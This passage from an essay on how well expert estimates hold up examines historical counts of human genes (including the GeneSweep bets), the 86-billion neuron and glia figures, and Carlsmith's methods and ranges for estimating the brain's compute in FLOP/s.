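| One cluster per gene, plus 5,000 stray clusters | 1,000 | 15,000 | 500 | 30,000 |

The stray clusters in the last row represent contamination, such as pieces of DNA that got into the RNA collection. They match no known gene, so the formula counts them as evidence of undiscovered genes.

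Dunham also applied the formula to real data. Chromosome 22 had 551 annotated genes, and 848 of the 43,278 clusters in one collection matched its sequence, or about one and a half clusters per annotated gene. The formula therefore gives about 28,000 genes in the whole genome. Counting every cluster as a separate gene would have given 43,278.

Published estimates from this method differed widely. In 1994 Chris Fields and colleagues estimated 60,000 to 70,000 genes, after allowing for some duplication. Many of their clusters consisted of a single fragment, and Dunham thought these might have inflated the total. In 2000 Brent Ewing and Phil Green estimated 35,000, while Feng Liang and colleagues estimated 120,000. Both of the 2000 teams had over a million fragments and had carefully removed contaminants.

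Dunham could not fully explain why the two estimates differed by a factor of 3.4. Ewing and Green found a matching cluster for 81% of their known genes, and Liang and colleagues for only 55% of theirs. A lower share suggests that the collection is missing more genes, which raises the estimate, but this difference would account for a factor of about 1.5. Dunham suggested that Liang and colleagues had also not allowed for non-overlapping clusters that belong to the same gene.

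RNA turned out to be a poor marker for genes, because cells also make RNA from a great deal of DNA that has no apparent function. In *CHESS*, Pertea, Shumate and colleagues (2018) assembled RNA from 9,795 human tissue samples and found transcripts at 668,018 places outside the genes already in the catalogues. After filtering, they counted only 224 of these places as potential new protein-coding genes.

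### Comparing human DNA with a pufferfish

Hugues Roest Crollius and colleagues at Genoscope, a French sequencing centre, searched human DNA for stretches that resembled the DNA of a small pufferfish. Evolution tends to preserve the parts of DNA that code for proteins, so a stretch that is similar in both species probably belongs to a gene. They compared the fish sequence with 42.4% of the human genome and found 42,066 matching stretches.

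The conversion to genes had three steps:

1. Dividing 42,066 by 0.424 gives about 99,000 matches in the whole genome.
2. On chromosome 22, 89% of the matches lay in genes and the rest in pseudogenes, which leaves about 88,000.
3. One set of known human genes averaged 3.18 matches per gene and another averaged 2.58, so dividing by each gives about 28,000 and 34,000 genes.

This range reflects only the difference between the two test sets. A total of 20,000 genes would require an average of about 4.4 matches per gene, far from the average in either test set, unless the share of matches that lay in genes was much smaller than the 89% found on chromosome 22.

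### Extrapolating from two finished chromosomes

The teams that sequenced chromosomes 21 and 22 could look for genes directly and extrapolated that the whole genome had 40,000 to 45,000. Dunham's group then searched chromosome 22 again with new data, found only 17 more genes, and discovered that some genes already listed were pieces of the same gene.

The two chromosomes make up 2.23% of the genome and have 744 confirmed genes. Simple scaling gives about 33,500 genes in total, or 39,000 if genes predicted only by software are included. Adjusting for how densely genes are packed on these chromosomes lowers the two figures to 30,500 and 35,500. Dunham used these calculations to estimate a range of 30,000 to 39,000, but also asked readers at Cold Spring Harbor, where there was a betting pool on the number, to put $5 on 40,000, just above this range.

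Estimates from individual chromosomes varied much more. After the adjustment for gene density, the confirmed genes on chromosome 21 implied a total of 21,000 and those on chromosome 22 implied 36,000, though the two should have agreed if the adjustment had worked. Dunham's single-chromosome estimates ran from 17,000 to 58,500, a range that includes the present count, but pooling the chromosomes hid most of this disagreement. A genome with 20,000 genes would have about 450 on a stretch the size of these two chromosomes combined, so either they are unusually rich in genes or some of the 744 weren't genes.

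### How the published ranges did

Gilbert estimated 100,000 genes, Antequera and Bird 80,000, Liang and colleagues 120,000, and Ewing and Green 35,000. An estimate from Ensembl, a public database of genes, was 38,000 in June 2000. All five estimates were too high, but they were single numbers without error bars, so there was no stated range for the true number to fall outside.

Six other estimates were ranges without probabilities. The table treats each as a 68% range, as Shlyakhter did with the population and energy forecasts, and uses 20,000 as the later value.

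| Estimate | Published range | Normalized deviation x |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and colleagues, RNA fragments | 60,000–70,000 | −9.0 |
| Teams that sequenced chromosomes 21 and 22 | 40,000–45,000 | −9.0 |
| Roest Crollius and colleagues, pufferfish | 28,000–34,000 | −3.7 |
| Dunham, updated chromosomes 21 and 22 | 30,000–39,000 | −3.2 |
| Commonly quoted range in the 1990s | 50,000–100,000 | −2.2 |
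| Lewin's textbook, early RNA experiments | 20,000–40,000 | −1.0 |

Only Lewin's range reaches the present count, at its lower edge. Even the two lowest estimates from 2000 missed by more than three standard uncertainties. The six tests are not independent, since several of the researchers used the chromosome 22 data. The x values also depend on how one interprets ranges given without a probability. Treating these as 95% ranges would double every x.

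All six deviations are negative, as expected from methods that share systematic errors. Counting pseudogenes, stray RNA or separate pieces of one gene always pushes the total up. The ranges were also narrow compared with the disagreement among experts. In the first four rows, the top of the range is only 13% to 30% above the bottom, while published and announced estimates at the time ran from 28,000 to 140,000. The errors look smaller in orders of magnitude, with the figure of 100,000 too high by 0.7 and Ewing and Green's 35,000 too high by 0.24.

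### The GeneSweep bets

In May 2000, Roest Crollius presented the pufferfish results at a genome meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Ewan Birney, a British bioinformatician in the audience, thought "This guy's mad!" and started a betting pool on the number of protein-coding genes, as Ledbetter and Utz recount in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)* for the US National Human Genome Research Institute. A bet cost $1 in 2000, $5 in 2001 and $20 after that, and the closest number would win.

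Accounts of the bets on the number of human genes disagree. On 30 April 2003, Genome Biology's *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* reported 165 bets by scientists, with a mean of 61,170, a low of 27,462 and a high of 153,478. Ledbetter and Utz report 228 votes by May 2000 and more than 460 by April 2003, ranging from fairly close to 20,000 to over 200,000.

The winning bets of 25,947 and 26,500 were both below 27,462, the lowest bet in the tally of 165. Betting stayed open until a symposium that began in late May 2003, so the winning bets probably came in after the tally or were missing from it. The tally must be a partial count, because there were already 228 votes in 2000 and nobody could withdraw a bet. The prize money also suggests this. Most people bet in 2000, when it cost a dollar, so 165 bets could have produced the final pot of $1,200 only if dozens of people had later paid $20.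 The lowest bet that any account gives exactly is 25,947.

Ensembl's count at the end of the contest was 24,847. Lee Rowen, a gene sequencer in Seattle, won with a bet of 25,947. After sequencing a gene about 1.8 million letters long, Rowen had concluded that genes were longer on average than people thought, and therefore fewer. This was Gilbert's calculation with a longer average gene. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that covers genetics, reported that only a handful of entrants had bet below 30,000, and Birney had bet 49,551.

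GeneSweep cannot show whether any one scientist was overconfident, because each bet was a single number with no range around it. John Quackenbush, who had worked on the estimate of 120,000, bet on 118,253 and said the figure was "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong". But the full range of bets did not include the answer, since all 165 in the Genome Biology tally were above Ensembl's 24,847. Because only the closest guess won, some bettors may have picked numbers they thought others would neglect, but that would not explain why so few picked low ones.

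Birney later said that scientists without data "revert to gossip and speculation". His explanation fits the bets better than it fits the published estimates, which were based on plenty of data and were still wrong.

### Moran's objection

The biochemist Larry Moran, who writes the blog Sandwalk, thinks the story of scientists shocked by a low gene count is a myth. In the post *Facts and Myths Concerning the Historical Estimates of the Number of Genes* (2007), Moran points out that many GeneSweep bets were between 40,000 and 50,000 and a fair number were below 40,000. Moran says the people who were shocked had ignored most of the evidence.

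The best of this evidence came from mutation rates. In 1972 the geneticist Susumu Ohno reasoned that each gene has about a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of suffering a harmful mutation. With 100,000 genes, there would be an average of one new harmful mutation per generation, more than he thought a species could bear. Ohno cited estimates of about 30,000 genes. RNA experiments also suggested low numbers, with about 20,000 different messenger RNAs in mouse embryos. Moran writes that by around 1980 the consensus was 30,000 genes at most, and that Gilbert's figure of 100,000 conflicted with most of the evidence even when Gilbert proposed it.

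Moran's objection is partly right. Judging geneticists only by the famous estimate of 100,000 makes them look worse than they were, and people who said only that there were fewer than 40,000 genes were correct. But a bet of 45,000 was more than twice the present count, and the mean of the 165 bets was three times the present count. The first analyses of the human genome itself also gave figures that were too high. Salzberg gives the 2001 figures as 31,000 protein-coding genes from the public project and 26,588 from the private effort led by Craig Venter. Venter's team listed about 12,000 more with weak evidence.

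The consensus Moran describes had a sound basis, but in 1992 the head of the US National Institutes of Health still told Congress that humans had well over 100,000 genes. A layperson looking for an expert figure in the 1990s would have found 100,000 much more easily than 30,000.

### Changing definitions of a gene

Estimates disagree partly because people count different things. Salzberg uses a broader definition of a gene than the bettors did, including any stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a functional RNA or into an RNA used to make a functional protein. Since 2008, better methods for reading RNA have revealed thousands of genes whose final product is RNA. Pertea and colleagues list 42,611 genes under this definition, of which 20,352 code for proteins. Dunham's 40,000 is close to the total, but Dunham was estimating protein-coding genes, and GeneSweep's rules excluded RNA genes.

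Definitions within the protein-coding group matter much less. Maquedano and colleagues traced the disagreements among today's catalogues to particular types of DNA. The largest group is 669 "readthrough" genes, in which the cell copies two neighbouring genes as one. Another 429 are fragments from which immune cells assemble antibodies and similar proteins. The disputed genes make up 12% of the combined list, so including or excluding them could not explain the difference between 35,000 and 20,000, let alone between 100,000 and 20,000.

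Estimates of the number of human protein-coding genes fell unevenly after sequencing. *Last rolls of the yoyo* (Southan, Poux and colleagues, 2017) lists review estimates of about 24,000 in 2004, 20,500 in 2007, 22,333 in 2010 and 19,000 in 2014. At the start of 2017, the counts in nine catalogues still ranged from 18,891 to 21,819. Maquedano and colleagues suggest that catalogues tend to list too many genes because researchers gain more from finding a new gene than from discrediting an old one, and because no experiment can prove that a stretch of DNA never codes for a protein. In 2014 Tress's group flagged 2,001 doubtful genes in one catalogue, and its curators later withdrew or reclassified 908 of them.

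### A hundred billion neurons and a trillion glia

The figure of 100 billion neurons was based on even less evidence than the figure of 100,000 genes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the original measurement and could not find one. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, she describes it as a number that authors could put in the first paragraph of a review "without ever bothering to give a reference". *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) recounts that estimates had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before neuroscientists settled on 100 billion around 1991.

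Textbooks also gave a trillion glia, ten for every neuron. In *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counts and found that the original data had always supported a ratio of about 1:1 for the whole brain, with 40 to 130 billion glia. Neuroscientists had agreed on the 10:1 ratio for half a century, so a survey of experts during those years would have found strong agreement on a ratio ten times too high.

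The usual way to count brain cells, stereology, is to count those in small samples of thin slices and scale up by volume. This is laborious for a whole brain and unreliable where cell density is uneven, and density varies greatly from one brain region to another. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got around this with the isotropic fractionator. They dissolve a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They stain the nuclei blue and count them in small samples under a microscope. An antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the nuclei belongs to neurons. Goriely notes that some types of neuron lack this protein, so the method may not count them as neurons.

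With this method Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, counted an average of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion other cells in the brains of four men. The second figure is an upper limit for glia because it also includes blood vessel cells. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, records that about 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with only a tenth of its mass.

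### Four brains, then five

The ± 8.1 billion in the 2009 result is the standard deviation among the four brains, so it describes how much the men differed from one another. Many readers will mistake it for the uncertainty of the average, which Goriely, a mathematician, worked out. The 2009 study gives the average, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest counts, which are enough to recover all four counts: 78.82, 79.72, 90.30 and 95.40 billion.

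The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, here 8.1 / √4, or about 4.1 billion. With a large sample, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Four brains give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so statisticians use a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which is 3.18 for four cases. The 95% range for the average man therefore extends about 13 billion either way, from 73 to 99 billion. The old figure of 100 billion is just outside it.

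Four years later Lent's group applied the same method to five women who had died between the ages of 71 and 84 without dementia. They counted 62.1 to 72.1 billion neurons per brain, averaging 67.3 billion. Goriely calculated a 95% range of about 61 to 73 billion for this average, and the range for the men begins at about 73 billion.

Bailey's comparison from the previous section can be applied here too. The averages are 18.8 billion apart, about four times their combined standard error of about 4.6 billion. Allowing for the tiny samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred if the two groups really had the same average. But the groups may really differ, because the men were younger and had heavier brains, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291 for the women. If the number of neurons grew in proportion to brain mass, scaling up the women's average would give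 78.6 billion, much closer to the men's. Within the group of five women, however, Goriely found no such relation, and the second-lightest brain had the most neurons.

Goriely also considers sex and age, but finds no good evidence that either explains the difference. One or both experiments may also have had a systematic error, for example from how the researchers cut up the brains or how long after death they did it. Nine brains are too few to tell which explanation is right. The average across all nine is about 76 billion, but it combines two groups that may really differ.

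Stereology, a different counting method, gives some support to the new counts. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* applied it to four Danish brains and found that the counts of Azevedo and colleagues, excluding the cerebellum, were within the normal range. The paper's own totals were at the lower end of that range. The range is wide, though. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer.

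In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), Lent, who worked on both studies, defends the figure against Goriely. Lent answers the criticism of the sample size by pointing to the difficulty of post-mortem research on human brains, and stresses that the method uses specific and universal cell markers. The new count is about 15% below the old one and also shows that glia are about as numerous as neurons. Lent still recommends using such estimates cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld also replied to Goriely. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, von Bartheld concedes that it would be absurd to say that every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but thinks that rough estimates and ranges are still justified.

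Lent's "around 86 billion" is compatible with Goriely's 73 to 99 billion for men, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. But Lent's title refers to the human brain in general, and the five women's brains in Lent's own study all had at least 16% fewer neurons than 86 billion. Goriely's criticism holds for anyone who quotes 86 billion as a precise average for the species.

The finding on glia has more evidence behind it, because both the new method and the older cell counts point to about one glial cell per neuron. Even so, some specialists resisted it. Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* reported that the neuroscientist Ben Barres, a leading expert on glia, was convinced that they make up at least 80% of the cells in the brain. He based this on how the amount of DNA in the brain changes during development.

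The dispute over the number of neurons hardly affects estimates of brain compute. Lowering the count from 100 billion to 86 billion reduces any estimate proportional to it by 0.07 orders of magnitude, and even using the lowest of the nine counts, 62 billion, would reduce it by only 0.2. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, and most brain-compute estimates start from the number of synapses, which is less certain than the number of neurons. The correction to the glia count is much larger, but it would matter only for estimates that assume glia do a substantial part of the brain's computing.

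## How brain-compute estimates are made and how wide their ranges are

Researchers could eventually check their estimates of the number of genes against a finished genome, but they have no comparable way to check estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, based on the brain's synapses, the work that some of its parts do, its energy use and its internal communication. The results run from about 10¹² to almost 10²² FLOP/s.

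### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith's study gives most of the weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduced every cell's signalling could therefore leave out much of the chemistry.

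The main calculation has three inputs:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second arriving at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the average number of synapses per neuron fall between 1,000 and 10,000, so a brain with about 10¹¹ neurons would have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay shortly after death.

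The second input, the average firing rate, is also uncertain. Recordings from living brains suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, may be nearly silent. The brain's energy use provides a separate check, because every spike uses energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the energy needed per spike to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the human cortex, or 0.94 if every assumption favours a low energy use per spike. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

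The third input is how much arithmetic it takes to represent the effect of one spike. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, called the synapse's weight. A computer can do this with one addition, or 1 FLOP. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to capture that. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as the high figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for other complications.

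| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | Counts from tissue samples |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | Recordings and energy use |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | Choice of model |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | |

### The cost of the neuron itself

Simulating how each neuron combines its inputs and whether it fires can take about as much compute as simulating the synapses, even though the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. This is because a synapse in this calculation needs compute only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, while a simulated neuron may need updating a thousand times a second or more.

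The cost depends on which model of a neuron one chooses. Here are five, with the costs that Carlsmith gives for 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model of one neuron | Cost per step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in many AI networks, which outputs its total input if positive and zero otherwise | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
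| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron | about 10⁷ FLOP every 1 ms | about 10²¹ |
| That detailed model itself | perhaps 10¹⁰ FLOP every 1 ms | perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith uses the first three as the low, middle and high estimates, and expects many computational neuroscientists to consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary.

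The brain also learns, mostly by changing the weights of its synapses. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how this works. A common family of rules strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Training an AI network by the usual method, gradient descent, takes roughly twice as much compute as running it. Several experts found 1 to 100 FLOP per spike reasonable for learning, so Carlsmith keeps the high end at 10¹⁷, but he names learning as one of the method's largest uncertainties.

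Brain cells also signal in other ways, which Carlsmith guesses add little to the brain's compute. Neuropeptides are large molecules that drift through the space between cells, and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate puts the energy use of a non-neuronal cell at about 3% of a neuron's. Carlsmith also relies on an impression that most neuroscientists treat these signals as secondary. That agreement deserves some caution, since the same field wrongly agreed for half a century that there were ten glia per neuron.

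Adding the estimates for synapses, neurons and learning would give about 3×10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith ignores the factor of three because the ranges are too arbitrary for that precision to be meaningful. The three calculations are not independent, so their shared upper figure of 10¹⁷ is less reassuring than it may look. Carlsmith started from 1 FLOP per spike and then checked which complications 10 to 100 times that amount would cover.

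The range from the synapse calculation would be cautious if its three inputs were the only sources of uncertainty. The inputs extend 0.5, 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude on either side of their midpoints. Multiplying all the low figures together and all the high figures together gives a range that extends 2 orders of magnitude either side. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives only about 1.2. But the range could still be too narrow, because the whole calculation may be the wrong one.

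### How the synapse calculation could be wrong

Carlsmith lists several ways the true requirement could be higher. The simplest is that a model might have to update every synapse each millisecond, while the calculation counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that often would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. At 1 FLOP per update, the low end of this range equals the top of the original one.

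Neurons may also do more than add up their inputs. A neuron receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites, which can process the signals before they reach the cell body. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, the fourth model in the table above. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Scaled up to the whole brain, the seven-layer network would need about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s.

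Carlsmith gives this result little weight on its own, because it was a single new study, it aimed to predict individual spikes very precisely, and Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might suffice. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had also suggested why branching should add little compute. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies a more complicated 10-FLOP operation, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten branches that each add 100 inputs and apply such an operation, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. A tree can't have more branches than inputs, so branching can't multiply the compute by more than about 11.

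This argument is again weak on timing, because it compares the compute the two neurons need at a single step, with every input active. If a simulation must compute the branches at every step but the synapses only when a spike arrives, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the total compute by 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith acknowledges this, but notes that many models of dendrites use fewer branches and that a simulation might not have to update them at every step.

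There are also reasons to think the range is too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Researchers have found that about ten variables could describe the activity of some local networks of thousands of neurons. If a model could work with such variables directly, it might need far fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Brains also had to evolve with slow, unreliable cells and a limited energy supply, and engineers may find more efficient ways to do the same jobs. Overall, Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

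### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then multiplies the compute the computer uses by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter.

The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a natural starting point for these estimates because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. It sends signals to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec's early estimate counted only edge and motion detection, and came to 10⁹ calculations per second for the whole retina. Carlsmith also used two newer neural networks that predict when ganglion cells fire.

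One of these networks, built by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues from recordings of salamander retinas, uses about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Almost all of this is shared early processing, so the total is nearly the same whether the network predicts ten cells or 2,500. Dividing it among 2,500 cells gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, while dividing it among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment gives about 2×10⁹. Carlsmith chose the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells, but admitted to having no clear sense of the right number. The higher figure would give 2×10¹⁵. The other network, trained on primate retinas, implies about 10¹⁴.

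The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, but uses only about 4,000 times as much energy, so the scaling factor depends on the measure. Multiplying the retina estimates from the two neural networks by 10³ to 10⁶ gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while multiplying Moravec's figure by the same factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. The retina may also not be representative of the brain, since it probably learns less and its signals flow almost entirely one way.

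The other starting point is the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. In 2020 an efficient image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needed about 10⁹ FLOP to label a picture, with roughly human accuracy on a standard test. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Getting from there to the whole brain requires two more numbers:

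whole-brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × (extra compute for fully human-level recognition) ÷ (share of the brain doing this job)

The extra compute is needed because the classifiers of the time failed on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, processed less visual detail than the eye and could recognize only 1,000 categories.

| | Extra compute | Share of the brain | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10× | 0.1–1% | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
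| Middle | 100× | 0.01–0.1% | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 1,000× | 0.003–0.03% | 3×10¹⁶–3×10¹⁷ |

These results overlap with the mechanistic range, but neither of the added numbers is a measurement. The factor of 1,000 includes a tenfold allowance that Carlsmith describes as pulled "out of thin air". He also questions whether the share of the brain is a meaningful quantity, because the visual cortex also deals with movement, prediction and learning, often with the same cells. The results also depend on the choice of task. A leading program that also located the objects in a picture used 300 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, so starting from it could have raised every figure by a few orders of magnitude. Carlsmith therefore treats the visual cortex figures as only weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

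### Landauer's principle and the brain's energy budget

The limit method estimates an upper bound on the brain's compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer described the minimum energy physically required to erase information, which is one kind of step in a computation.

One bit of computer memory is in one of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 regardless of what it held before, so two possible states become one. Physicists measure how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in by its entropy, which is the natural logarithm of that number multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, k. Halving the number of possibilities therefore lowers the memory's entropy by k × ln 2. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as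 the memory loses. The computer pays for that gain by releasing heat, and the amount of heat is the gain in entropy multiplied by the temperature, T:

minimum energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Boltzmann's constant is 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and the brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin. The product of these two numbers and ln 2 (0.69) is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, the brain can therefore erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second.

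Converting this to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. If it is one bit, the ceiling is 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. An ordinary operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 10²¹. Today's digital circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps, about 512 for one 8-bit multiplication in an efficient design, which lowers the ceiling to about 10¹⁹.

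But a brain doesn't have to work like any of these circuits. A computation can avoid erasing information if it keeps enough to reconstruct its inputs. For example, a multiplier that stores one nonzero input alongside the product erases nothing, because dividing the product by that input gives the other. In principle, engineers could run any computation this way with modestly more time and memory. Landauer's principle therefore limits how many bits the brain can erase, but not how many FLOP a computer would need to match it.

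To close the gap, some of the experts argued from the brain's hardware. A machine that computes without erasing bits saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and the brain's parts waste a great deal. A single spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, while the minimum for erasing a bit is 0.69 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT. The brain uses at most about 2×10²⁰ of these molecules per second, so if it needs at least one to do the work of a FLOP, matching the brain requires around 10²⁰ FLOP/s or less. Paul Christiano, another Open Philanthropy adviser, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten, which would lower the requirement to less than 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

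Carlsmith finds these arguments persuasive but not airtight, and notes that the strongest of them hardly depend on Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, disagreed. He thought it possible that some of the brain's processes also come close to erasing no bits.

### Comparing communication

The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly and did not check, compares how fast information moves in brains and in computers. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network. It found that eight top supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per step. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

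Christiano compared the brain with a V100 chip. By a rough estimate, the chip moves information at least ten times as fast as the brain does, which suggests that its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Comparing memory instead gives an estimate thousands of times higher. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10¹⁷ to 3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

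### The stated probabilities

After weighing the four methods, Carlsmith concludes that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not match a human brain at the tasks it performs, given the right software. He thinks it unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. An appendix gives a few more detailed probabilities, but they apply only to one type of brain model, for which the median estimate is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

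Carlsmith calls the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible but gives no probability that the true figure lies inside it. Readers who treat it as a 90% range will misjudge Carlsmith's uncertainty. The report gives a chance of under 10% that the true figure exceeds 10²¹, which is ten thousand times the top of the range, and it gives no matching figure for the lower end. Carlsmith explains that more specific probabilities would depend on how efficient software could ever become, which the report did not investigate.

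Carlsmith also warns that little if any of his evidence is conclusive. He did not try to consult a representative sample of experts, and he suspects that his selection favoured people sympathetic to low figures. He spoke to people who knew about a relevant subject, were willing to talk, or came through a recommendation or professional connection. Many of them said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition people trained in and the wish for their own research to be tractable. Expert opinion supports several steps of the argument, including the choice of neuron models, the budget for learning and the small allowance for other signals, so a bias towards simple models would lower all of these together.

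### Estimates for different levels of biological detail

Twelve years before Carlsmith's study, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took a different approach in a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain's workings into a computer. They estimated the compute needed at each of several levels of biological detail, without committing to one. Carlsmith reports some of these estimates.

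| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, the small molecules in the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| States of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus seemed to be that emulation requires a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and the metabolome, for which compute estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude. The poll is weak evidence because such a workshop attracts particular kinds of people, but even this small group could not agree on a narrower range.

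Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for individual spikes, 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, although both models use neurons and spikes. The difference comes mainly from counting FLOP at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom generally multiplied the number of elements by the FLOP each needs per step and by the number of steps per second. For 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps, this gives 10¹⁹, so Carlsmith suspects that their 10¹⁸ is inconsistent with their method. Counting the 10 FLOP only when a spike arrives, once a second, would give 10¹⁶.

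The two projects differ partly because they have different purposes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, and an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. Carlsmith estimates only the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks as well as a brain does, which could be much less than an emulation needs.

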